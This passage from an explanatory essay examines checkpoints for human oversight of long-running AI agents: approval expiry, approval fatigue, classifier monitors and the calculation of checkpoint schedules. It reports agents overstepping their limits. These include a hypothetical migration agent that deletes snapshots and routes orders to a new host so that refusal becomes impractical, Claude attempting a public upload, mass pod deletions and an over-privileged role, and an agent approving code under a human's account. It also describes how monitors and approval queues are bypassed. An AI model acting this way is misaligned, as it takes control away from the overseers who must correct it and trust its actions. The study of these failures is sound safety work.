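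In the sensor network and the cloud simulator, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and about the same share had changed after eight. Verdicts there probably flip back and forth, which violates the assumption that an overturned fact stays overturned. An approval in these systems is therefore almost as unreliable after one step as after eight.

Changes during the weekend migration would probably come in clusters, because colleagues make several changes when they log in and none while they sleep. Suppose changes in the toy calculation still average one per hundred steps but arrive in bursts of five. A burst then starts on only one step in 500, and the approval has a 0.82 chance of remaining valid for 100 steps.

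Clustered changes are less reassuring when the agent causes them. An agent that abandons its copying method may change the data, the schedule and the test results within a few steps, and the engineer's approval depended on all three. The number of steps since an approval is therefore a poor measure of whether the approval is still reliable, and a poor basis for deciding when the agent should ask again.

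### A refusal that costs too much

Refusing the traffic switch does little harm only while the old database is complete. Suppose the tool that copies new orders across keeps failing, so at noon on Saturday the agent starts sending them straight to the new host. It doesn't treat this as switching traffic, because customers' account pages still use the old database.

At eight on Sunday evening the agent stops, as instructed, and asks whether it may switch traffic. The request contains accurate information and comes before the switch. But if customers place 400 orders an hour, 12,800 orders now exist only on the new host. The engineer may see from the test results that the new host is too slow and still have to approve the switch, because refusing would mean moving those orders back by hand or losing them.

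Economists study a related problem called hold-up, in which one side has to renegotiate an agreement from a weak position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that when the action specified in a contract turns out to be wrong, the person who hired the agent may have to pay to change it, and the original contract sets the terms for that bargain. The database agent can put the engineer in a similar position without bargaining or wanting anything, because the work it has already done determines what the engineer would lose by refusing.

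Waiting can also do harm. Shraga and colleagues warn that holding back an action "is not inherently safe", so whether it helps to let an approval expire depends on what the system does instead. Doing nothing before the migration starts leaves a working database, but doing nothing on Sunday evening, partway through, leaves customers' orders in one place and their accounts in another.

There is little experimental evidence on how often agents make refusal impractical. Ma and colleagues, for example, recorded whether agents kept a protection and finished the task, but not how hard it would have been to reverse their work. The argument rests mainly on how projects work, and it applies to human contractors as well.

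### Could a longer list of checkpoints prevent this?

After a bad weekend, the engineer could add checkpoints for firewall changes, snapshots and new orders. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give reasons to think such a list would never be complete. They draw on the economics of contracts, where the ideal is a contract that covers every action in every possible situation. People can't write one because they don't think of everything, and because working out and writing down every case costs too much. Some conditions are also impossible to describe clearly or to verify. Sometimes it is better to leave a question open because the parties will know more later.

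Their paper is about reward functions, the scoring rules used to train some AI systems, so applying it to checkpoints is an analogy. The analogy fits quite well because the engineer can't predict every fault, won't spend a month writing rules for a weekend job, and would struggle to define "ask me if something looks odd" precisely enough for software to check.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a worker is paid to carry boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it would have consequences. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Agents built on language models probably have more of the worker's common sense than that robot, but the PocketOS deletion shows that an overseer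 can't rely on it.

The main objection to this argument is that a rule doesn't have to name each danger. "Ask before sending company data outside the company" covers websites that nobody has thought of. Maskin and Tirole (1999) make a similar point in economics. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, they argue that parties can write an optimal contract without describing or even foreseeing future events, provided they can estimate the probabilities of their possible payoffs. Likewise, the engineer may not foresee a full disk, but can foresee that losing customer data would be a disaster and write a rule about that.

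Maskin (2002) notes in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that the theorem shows only that being unable to describe events in advance need not leave the parties worse off. Other obstacles to a complete contract may remain. For an agent, one obstacle is that it must recognise during the run that a particular command will cause the loss the rule covers.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode applies broad rules of this kind, and Anthropic describes three incidents in which the classifier stopped the company's own agents. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Someone planning checkpoints in advance for saving a report to a drive would be very unlikely to list that site as a danger.

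In a second incident, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the role.

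These are strong examples of broad rules working after a plan has changed or gone wrong, but Anthropic selected them, and they don't show how many similar actions got through. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to defeat it, the classifier still missed 7% of them after improvements. An agent's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

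Better evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who built a system that attaches requirements to the effects of an action. For example, an agent may upload a file only if a valid scan covers its current contents, whichever tool or sequence of steps the agent uses. Agents without this system lost a required protection 97 times, while agents with it never did in 576 runs. The requirements held through every change of plan, but somebody still had to write them in advance. Blocking alone also left more tasks unfinished. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks if the system just refused unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if the system also offered guidance on a safe alternative.

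Broad rules can block safe operations, and Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a working database in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting an unused file, and changed something just before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others were harmless, such as an update to an audit record. One guard blocked the operation if the relevant record had changed in any way, and another checked a written list of safety conditions.

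Neither guard let an unsafe operation through in the situations the list covered. The guard that reacted to any change blocked the operation after 80% of the harmless changes, while the list-based guard never did. The researchers then tested both guards on five dangers the list didn't mention, including an approval that expired at the last moment and a file that another job had just started to use. The list-based guard missed all five, every time. The broader guard stopped three. It missed the other two because the important change was in a different part of the database.

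This small test supports both sides. A list fails on whatever its writer left out, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would predict, and a broad rule catches some of those cases even though nobody anticipated them. But the broad rule also causes many needless stops, and only observed events can trigger it.

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) describes a similar trade-off in law. Precise rules usually take more work to create, while general standards take more work to interpret and apply. Setting a speed limit takes some work, but drivers can then follow it easily. If the law only says "drive safely", drivers and courts have to work out what that means. For an agent, the extra work of applying a broad standard comes during the run, when a person or a classifier has to decide whether a particular command is destructive.

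A broad rule also helps with some of the engineer's problems more than others. "Ask before changing anything that protects customer data" should make the agent ask before both the firewall change and the deletion of the snapshots. It wouldn't keep an approval from expiring while the agent copied a table again, and it might not apply when the agent began sending orders to the new host. During a weekend of constant small changes, the agent would also send the engineer many requests, and the one about the snapshots might look much like the rest.

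## Do people still exercise judgement at the checkpoints that remain?

A well-timed checkpoint can still fail because the overseer approves without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, which occurs when people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

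### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

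The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

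Because of this overlap, the testers would have added little as a safety net behind the classifier, which is how people often think of human review. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

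Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the decline, but even early on about five testers in six approved the command, so most of the problem was there before anyone had much time to tire. Anthropic's article also doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to insert the command. If they inserted it after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers and may have been less careful from the start.

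The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to build and run these systems, cites five experiments in which people checked an AI's answers more when errors mattered more or checking was easier. An engineer guarding a real customer database would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

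Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. It gave no figures for how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases. Auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use, partly because it didn't check file edits.

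No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of coding agents, agreed in a blog post that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the classifier would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted independent testing of Anthropic's related claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

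### What users approve, and when they stop looking

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, almost as many as someone who approves them all without reading.

Standing permissions are better evidence, because they show users choosing not to see requests at all. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. The share of users with such hand-written rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

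Some of these users may have judged the risk acceptable, for instance because the agent was working in an isolated copy of the project. Others just want the prompts to go away. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users about permission prompts before testing a new permission system. Thirteen said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read them carefully.

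Software practitioners gave a more favourable account of themselves in a larger survey. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 of them how they handle permission requests and allowed multiple answers. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful review defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

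In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That should help with the most serious commands, but it is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. People may overestimate how careful they are. They may also intend to check these requests closely but fail to recognise them, since recognising one requires reading it.

Habitual approval has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file. The user would need to see the script or its likely effects to recognise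 the danger, because even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't reveal it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

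Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm. Suppose each mode produced ten harmful sessions and the safety system flagged them all. If it flagged 160 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them would be harmful. If it flagged 420 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the share would be 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

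Users also chose their own mode, so one group may have had more people with riskier work or different habits. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little independent support for the claim that manual approval is less safe.

### Higher detection in a shorter session

People did much better in an experiment outside software development. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the day's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

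Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's study. Differences between the two tasks would help explain the gap. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. What counted as overreach was also partly a matter of taste. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider dangerous.

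Another group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already at work. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Participants in the rule-writing group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

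Yan's study can't show why the rule-writers were more lenient, and participants had no real money or messages at stake. But they reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, including the one that blocked the least, which suggests that an overseer can't judge a checkpoint by how much control it seems to provide.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether the work was correct in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty work when it caused a visible failure, but they often missed defects the agent introduced that still passed the checks, and they remained confident. Some inspected the work, but with general checks that couldn't expose the defect.

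People may still give proper attention to a request that is rare and obviously important. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use websites with manipulative designs, people almost always examined an action when the agent asked them directly, such as before placing an order. Outside those moments, supervising the agent narrowed their attention to the path it had chosen, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs around it.

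### Plans get closer attention, but before the run

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They have good reasons to. Wang and colleagues found that plans and previews of file changes give the overseer the most information, while the usual prompt for a single command gives the least. Rejecting a plan also wastes almost no work.

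But the two rejection rates measure different things. A user might reject a plan because it covers too much, uses an unwanted tool or makes them reconsider the goal. Rejecting a plan is often part of working out what to do, whereas most commands are routine. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not how many dangerous plans they catch.

The greater difficulty is timing, because people examine the plan most carefully before the agent has met any obstacles, when they can't assess changes it hasn't made yet. The engineer might question every step on Friday evening, then approve the firewall change on Saturday with one tap on a phone.

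In the workflow studied in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), a person had to approve four documents in turn before the agent could start: a product decision, a specification, a plan and a task list. A separate AI reviewer also checked each document. In the four projects with surviving review reports, its first review found a fault serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, so checking the documents was worthwhile.

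Changes still appeared after all four approvals. During execution, the main agent checked the project files for changes that no task had declared, and it flagged 11 of 247 checks. Most of the flagged changes came from the authors' new requests and the software environment, and few came from an agent exceeding its instructions. The workflow required the main agent to stop each time, but it did so only four times. It missed other undeclared changes or accepted them as a new starting point.

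Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves and had no comparison group, so their numbers can't show how well the approach works elsewhere. The numbers do show that even four careful approvals can't settle what happens later, partly because the approver keeps changing the work.

### When the approval step controls nothing

Human review can fail as a safeguard across a whole institution. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial risk-assessment tools in the US. These policies let governments use algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, as long as a person oversees each decision.

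Green compared what the policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The vast majority of that research suggested that people can't reliably do the job the policies give them. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before using the algorithm.

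Jarmak argues that this conclusion applies less strongly to software. A code reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the release, while a judge can't test a prediction about a defendant in the same way. This is a fair limit on Green's argument, but it helps only if the overseer has those tools and time to use them, and someone answering a one-line prompt on a phone has neither. Jarmak also notes that nearly all research on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, so there is little direct evidence for either the optimistic or the pessimistic reading.

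Jarmak's own approval queue, which was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, failed for a different reason. An audit found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and that commands could run without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. The system could report that approval existed even though the action had bypassed the person. Closer attention from that person would not have helped, because refusing the action might not have stopped it.

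At Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up, nobody could tell from the approval records who had made the decisions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reviewed the company's records for a period when every change to its main code needed approval from somebody other than the author. For 71 of 263 changes, the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. In some of these approvals the agent passed on Manji's decision, and in others it made the decision itself. GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded both kinds as ordinary approvals by Manji.

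A company can find such faults by testing what happens when someone refuses. Before the weekend, the engineer could reject a practice traffic switch and check whether the agent can still carry it out by another route.

### Why better placement isn't enough

Once the agent has deleted the snapshots, the checkpoint before the final deletion comes too late, however attentive the engineer is. Moving it to just before the agent deletes the snapshots would fix the timing, but the checkpoint would still achieve nothing if the engineer approved out of habit.

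When someone at Bashi AI changed code after approval, GitHub automatically cancelled the approval. The company's records show that this happened 106 times, on 84 proposed changes, and that reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the code was merged. The rule stopped code from being merged on an outdated approval, but it couldn't ensure that the new review was thorough. One engineer told Manji that approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update had left the proposed change as it was. That is reasonable if nothing relevant has changed, but the record of such an approval looks the same as the record of a careful second review.

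Adding relevant checkpoints can even make attention worse, because each one uses up some of it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the formula is:

`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − 25))`

In a simulation with 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and never catches less than 20%. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The filter let some dangerous actions pass, but this did less harm than tiring the reviewer.

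Turan assumed this fatigue curve and says nobody has yet measured one for people reviewing agents. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions, which suggests that the real curve may start much lower. If so, cutting the number of requests would help but wouldn't be enough, and the requests themselves would need to make people think.

One way to make overseers exercise judgement is to ask a question they can't answer without checking. Instead of answering "Approve deletion?", an engineer could have to name the backup that would remain. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which steps that forced them to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so a company that judges its checkpoints by user satisfaction may remove the ones that work best.

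*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The company could test the engineer on Saturday with a fake request to delete the only remaining backup, which would delete nothing if approved. If the engineer approved it, a colleague could take over before the agent asked to switch the traffic on Sunday night.

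## Can the best checkpoint schedule be calculated before the task starts?

People have limited attention, so it makes sense to calculate in advance where a check would be most useful. Computer engineers have done similar calculations since the 1970s. These calculations work well when someone knows the steps of a job and how often each one fails, and can safely repeat any step that fails. A long agent run such as the weekend migration may meet none of these conditions.

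### A rule for saving a computer's work

In computing, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state, from which the program can restart after a crash. Frequent saving takes up a lot of time, but rare saving means repeating more work after each crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived a simple rule for balancing the two:

`interval = √(2 × cost of a check × mean time between failures)`

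Each check here takes up the time needed to save. Doubling the interval between checks halves the time spent saving, but it also doubles the work lost to each failure, because a failure strikes halfway through an interval on average. The total loss is smallest when the time spent saving and the time lost to failures are about equal, and setting them equal gives the formula.

Young applied the rule to an IBM computer that ran for about 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

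Suppose an engineer needs two minutes to check an agent's work, and the agent makes a serious mistake every 100 minutes on average. The rule gives √(2 × 2 × 100), or 20 minutes between checks. If the work then becomes harder and mistakes come every 25 minutes, the best interval falls to 10 minutes.

An engineer who had set the interval at 20 minutes would now be checking too rarely. By Young's full formula, checks and repeated work would take up 10.8 of every 25 minutes, compared with 8.8 at the shorter interval. The loss is significant but limited, because the calculated interval depends on the square root of the failure rate, so an error in the rate produces a proportionally smaller error in the interval.

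However, Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. An agent's mistake can go unnoticed until the next check, and then all the work since the previous check may need repeating, instead of half of it on average. In that case, the 2 drops out of the formula, and the best intervals in the example become about 14 and 7 minutes.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out this version for language-model agents. In their model, a perfect checker examines the work every *k* steps, and the agent repeats the whole segment if it contains an error. For a task of *n* steps, the expected cost is:

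`cost = (n / k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^(−k)`

Here *c* is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and *e* is the chance of an error at each step. The last factor is the average number of attempts needed to get a segment right. When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the best *k* is roughly √(*c* / *e*).

The formula was tested on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous answer. The model made an error on about 4.9% of steps. When a check took as much work as one step, the formula gave a best interval of four steps and predicted total work equal to 24.4 steps. The measured total was 24.2. The formula also correctly predicted the best of the tested intervals when a check took as much work as four steps or sixteen.

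This is good evidence that people can calculate a schedule in advance for a suitable task. But the chain of calculations never changed, the checker was a program that made no mistakes, and repeating a segment did no harm. Even under these conditions, the error rate varied sharply between points in the chain, so using a single rate for all steps was a simplification.

### A schedule for a person checking an agent

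Saving at regular intervals doesn't account for differences between steps. *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (Toueg and Babaoğlu, 1983) does so by treating a job as a known sequence of tasks, each with its own running time, chance of success, and time needed to save and restore the work. Its algorithm finds the save points that minimise the expected total time. It considers only the boundaries between tasks, because a program can't safely stop just anywhere, such as in the middle of a database transaction.

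Toueg and Babaoğlu warned that going back to a saved state helps only with temporary faults. If the cause remains, the job will fail again however often it restarts. A person can do more by finding the mistake and telling the agent how to avoid it, but this takes the person's time.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built that time into a schedule. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One also said that having to check every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. In most trials, people dealt with errors in the same order:

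1. **Confirm.** The user looks at the current result and decides whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, the user goes through the steps since the last check until they find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the wrong step and every step after it.

The model assigns a time to each of these activities. It also gives each step a probability of success, assuming all earlier steps were right. Once the agent makes a mistake, the model counts every later step as wrong until the user intervenes.

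Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*. The model has to choose the step *j* after which the user should look again. The expected user time from that point to the end of the task is:

`T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]`

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. V(*j*) is the expected time still needed after the user has verified step *j*, assuming all later checks are in the best places. The probability of no error is the product of the success rates from step *i* + 1 to step *j*. The probability that the first error occurs at step *m* is the product of the success rates of the steps before *m*, multiplied by the chance that *m* fails.

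After an error at step *m*, only the work up to step *m* − 1 counts as verified, so the formula ends with V(*m* − 1). The corrected step can fail again with the same probability as before.

The best choice at each point depends on the choices after it, so the calculation runs backwards. It finds the best check with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on back to the start. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming.

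### A five-step example

In the paper's example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, such as a minute. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time for correcting errors because it doesn't affect the best places for checks.

When only step 5 remains, the user has to check after it. This takes one minute. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case inspecting and redoing it takes two more minutes and the user is back in the same position. So:

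`V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4))`

`V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53 minutes`

When steps 4 and 5 remain, checking after each one takes 3.06 minutes on average, while a single check after step 5 takes 2.39. The user should therefore let the agent do both steps first. Working back to the start gives the whole schedule:

| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected user time left |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 minutes |
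| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 minutes |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 minutes |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 minutes |
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 minutes |

These results match the paper's schedule if its starting points are numbered by the step about to run.

If the agent makes no mistakes, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The early check is worthwhile because there is a 51% chance that at least one of the first two steps is wrong, and without the check the agent would build three more steps on that mistake.

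The schedule also covers what to do after an error. If the user finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to the end of step 3. With this schedule, the user can expect to spend about 7.5 minutes in total, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on a shopping task, an image-editing task and Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with per-step success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93%. Participants watched prepared runs in which the researchers had planted an error. They did each type of task once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end.

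The calculated checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) said they preferred these checks, while seven preferred checking only at the end.

Most of the benefit came from catching early errors. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. That is encouraging given the evidence on approval fatigue, but sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so we can't tell from them whether people would still pay attention on the second night of a migration.

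The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, even for these tasks. The main comparison seems to cover only runs with an error, where an early check can help. By the study's success rates, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks in those runs only add time. The preference figure has a similar problem, because six of the seven runs that each participant saw contained an error.

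The experiment also compared the calculated schedule only with a single check at the end. To test other schedules, the researchers simulated users who checked after randomly chosen steps, with 5,000 runs for each checking frequency. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks, so choosing a sensible number of checks mattered much more than placing them exactly. Placement may matter more when some steps are much riskier than others, but the experiment couldn't test this because it used one success rate for all the steps in each task.

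### Where the assumptions fail

The model requires the sequence of steps as an input. The engineer has a sequence on Friday evening. But when the copying tool fails and the agent decides to copy a large table in pieces, it adds several steps for which the engineer has no success rates, and an instruction to check "after step 3" may no longer refer to anything.

The model also works only if each result is clearly right or wrong and the user can tell which. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where the agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Whether that is a mistake depends on the traveller. Similarly, the engineer may not know whether a small difference in record counts means data is missing or a few customers have just placed orders.

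When a user approves a result, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct, so if the user carelessly approves a wrong result, the model counts the hidden mistake as verified. Suppose 5% of results are wrong, and an overseer approves 86% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. If the overseer also rejects 3% of the good results, 4.5% of the approved results are wrong, only slightly less than the 5% before review. Anyone who calculates a schedule by assuming perfect checks would greatly overestimate how many mistakes this overseer catches.

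Success rates are hard to estimate because errors tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents doing computer tasks got the next step wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step, but 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software engineering, the rates were 3.0% and 40.4%. One reason may be that agents repeat mistakes they can see in their own earlier work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks fit this pattern, although deciding which steps were wrong was partly subjective.

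The model's success rates should be calculated only from steps that follow a correct step. An average over all the steps in a log would include errors that follow other errors. For the computer tasks, if each step depended only on the one before it, the average error rate would be about 11%, twice the right figure, and the schedule would include too many checks.

The assumption that an agent never recovers by itself is also too strict. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps without help. Better models may recover more often, which would reduce the need for checks. Wang and colleagues, who traced the causes of failed runs, warn that simply multiplying success rates can be far off in either direction. One reason is that an agent can repair its errors and still succeed.

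Zhou and colleagues based their assumptions about agents on older systems. They cite success rates of 30% to 60% for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and describe long tasks as having about 30 steps. Agents now complete game builds that take around a thousand tool calls. If each step had a 93% chance of success, the chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake would be practically zero, so today's agents must make far fewer serious mistakes or repair most of them.

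The method still works with newer figures, but the schedules it produces change a lot. For a 16-step image-editing task, the schedule has a check after nearly every step when the success rate is 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when the rate is 99%. On tasks as short as those in the experiment, a reliable agent might therefore get the schedule that participants disliked.

### Saving time is different from preventing harm

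The model optimizes only for the user's time, and it measures an error only by the time needed to find and repair it. That is reasonable for a shopping basket, where the agent can remove the wrong item. It doesn't work for the database snapshots, which can't be recovered once lost if there is no other copy.

The engineer could try to represent this danger by giving the deletion a very long redo time, which would help a little. If redoing step 5 in the example took 20 minutes instead of one, the best schedule would add a check after step 4, so the user would make sure the earlier work was right before the agent took step 5.

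But every check in the model comes after the work it inspects. Even with a check after every step, the engineer would discover that the snapshots were gone only after the agent had finished step 5, too late to save them. Protecting them would require a permission prompt before the deletion.

Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest that future versions account for money, risk and emotional strain as well as time, and include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The calculation wouldn't produce a mandatory check before deletion; somebody would have to decide beforehand that deletion is too dangerous to leave to an average.

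People in the experiment wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer for trivial ones, such as buying groceries. The model doesn't account for importance, so its schedule could have more checks for groceries than for flights if the agent made mistakes much more often with groceries.

It also doesn't account for what happens when nobody answers. The experiment measured confirmation time in seconds, with the participant already at the screen, but an engineer at home may take hours to respond.

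### Calculating the schedule again during the run

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial remedy when plans change. If the user finds a mistake but the agent keeps the same steps, the original table still shows when to check next. If the agent changes its steps, the system recalculates the schedule from the last verified step, using the new plan.

Suppose that in the five-step example, the user has just verified step 2, and the agent replaces the last three steps with a new method that works only half the time at each step. The old schedule, with its single check at the end, would now take the user 14.3 minutes on average. Recalculating the schedule puts a check after every step and cuts the expected time to 12 minutes.

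The calculation is easy, but a person or program first has to detect that the plan has changed. For instance, the migration agent might start sending orders to the new host without reporting it. Software could check the written plan for changes, but an agent can also depart from its plan without rewriting it.

The system then needs a complete list of the remaining steps. An agent recovering from a failed copy may know only the next two or three, because the rest depend on whether the new method works. The example could be solved backwards only because its end was known. The engineer could list rough stages instead, such as "copy the remaining tables", but each stage might contain hundreds of commands and several risky decisions.

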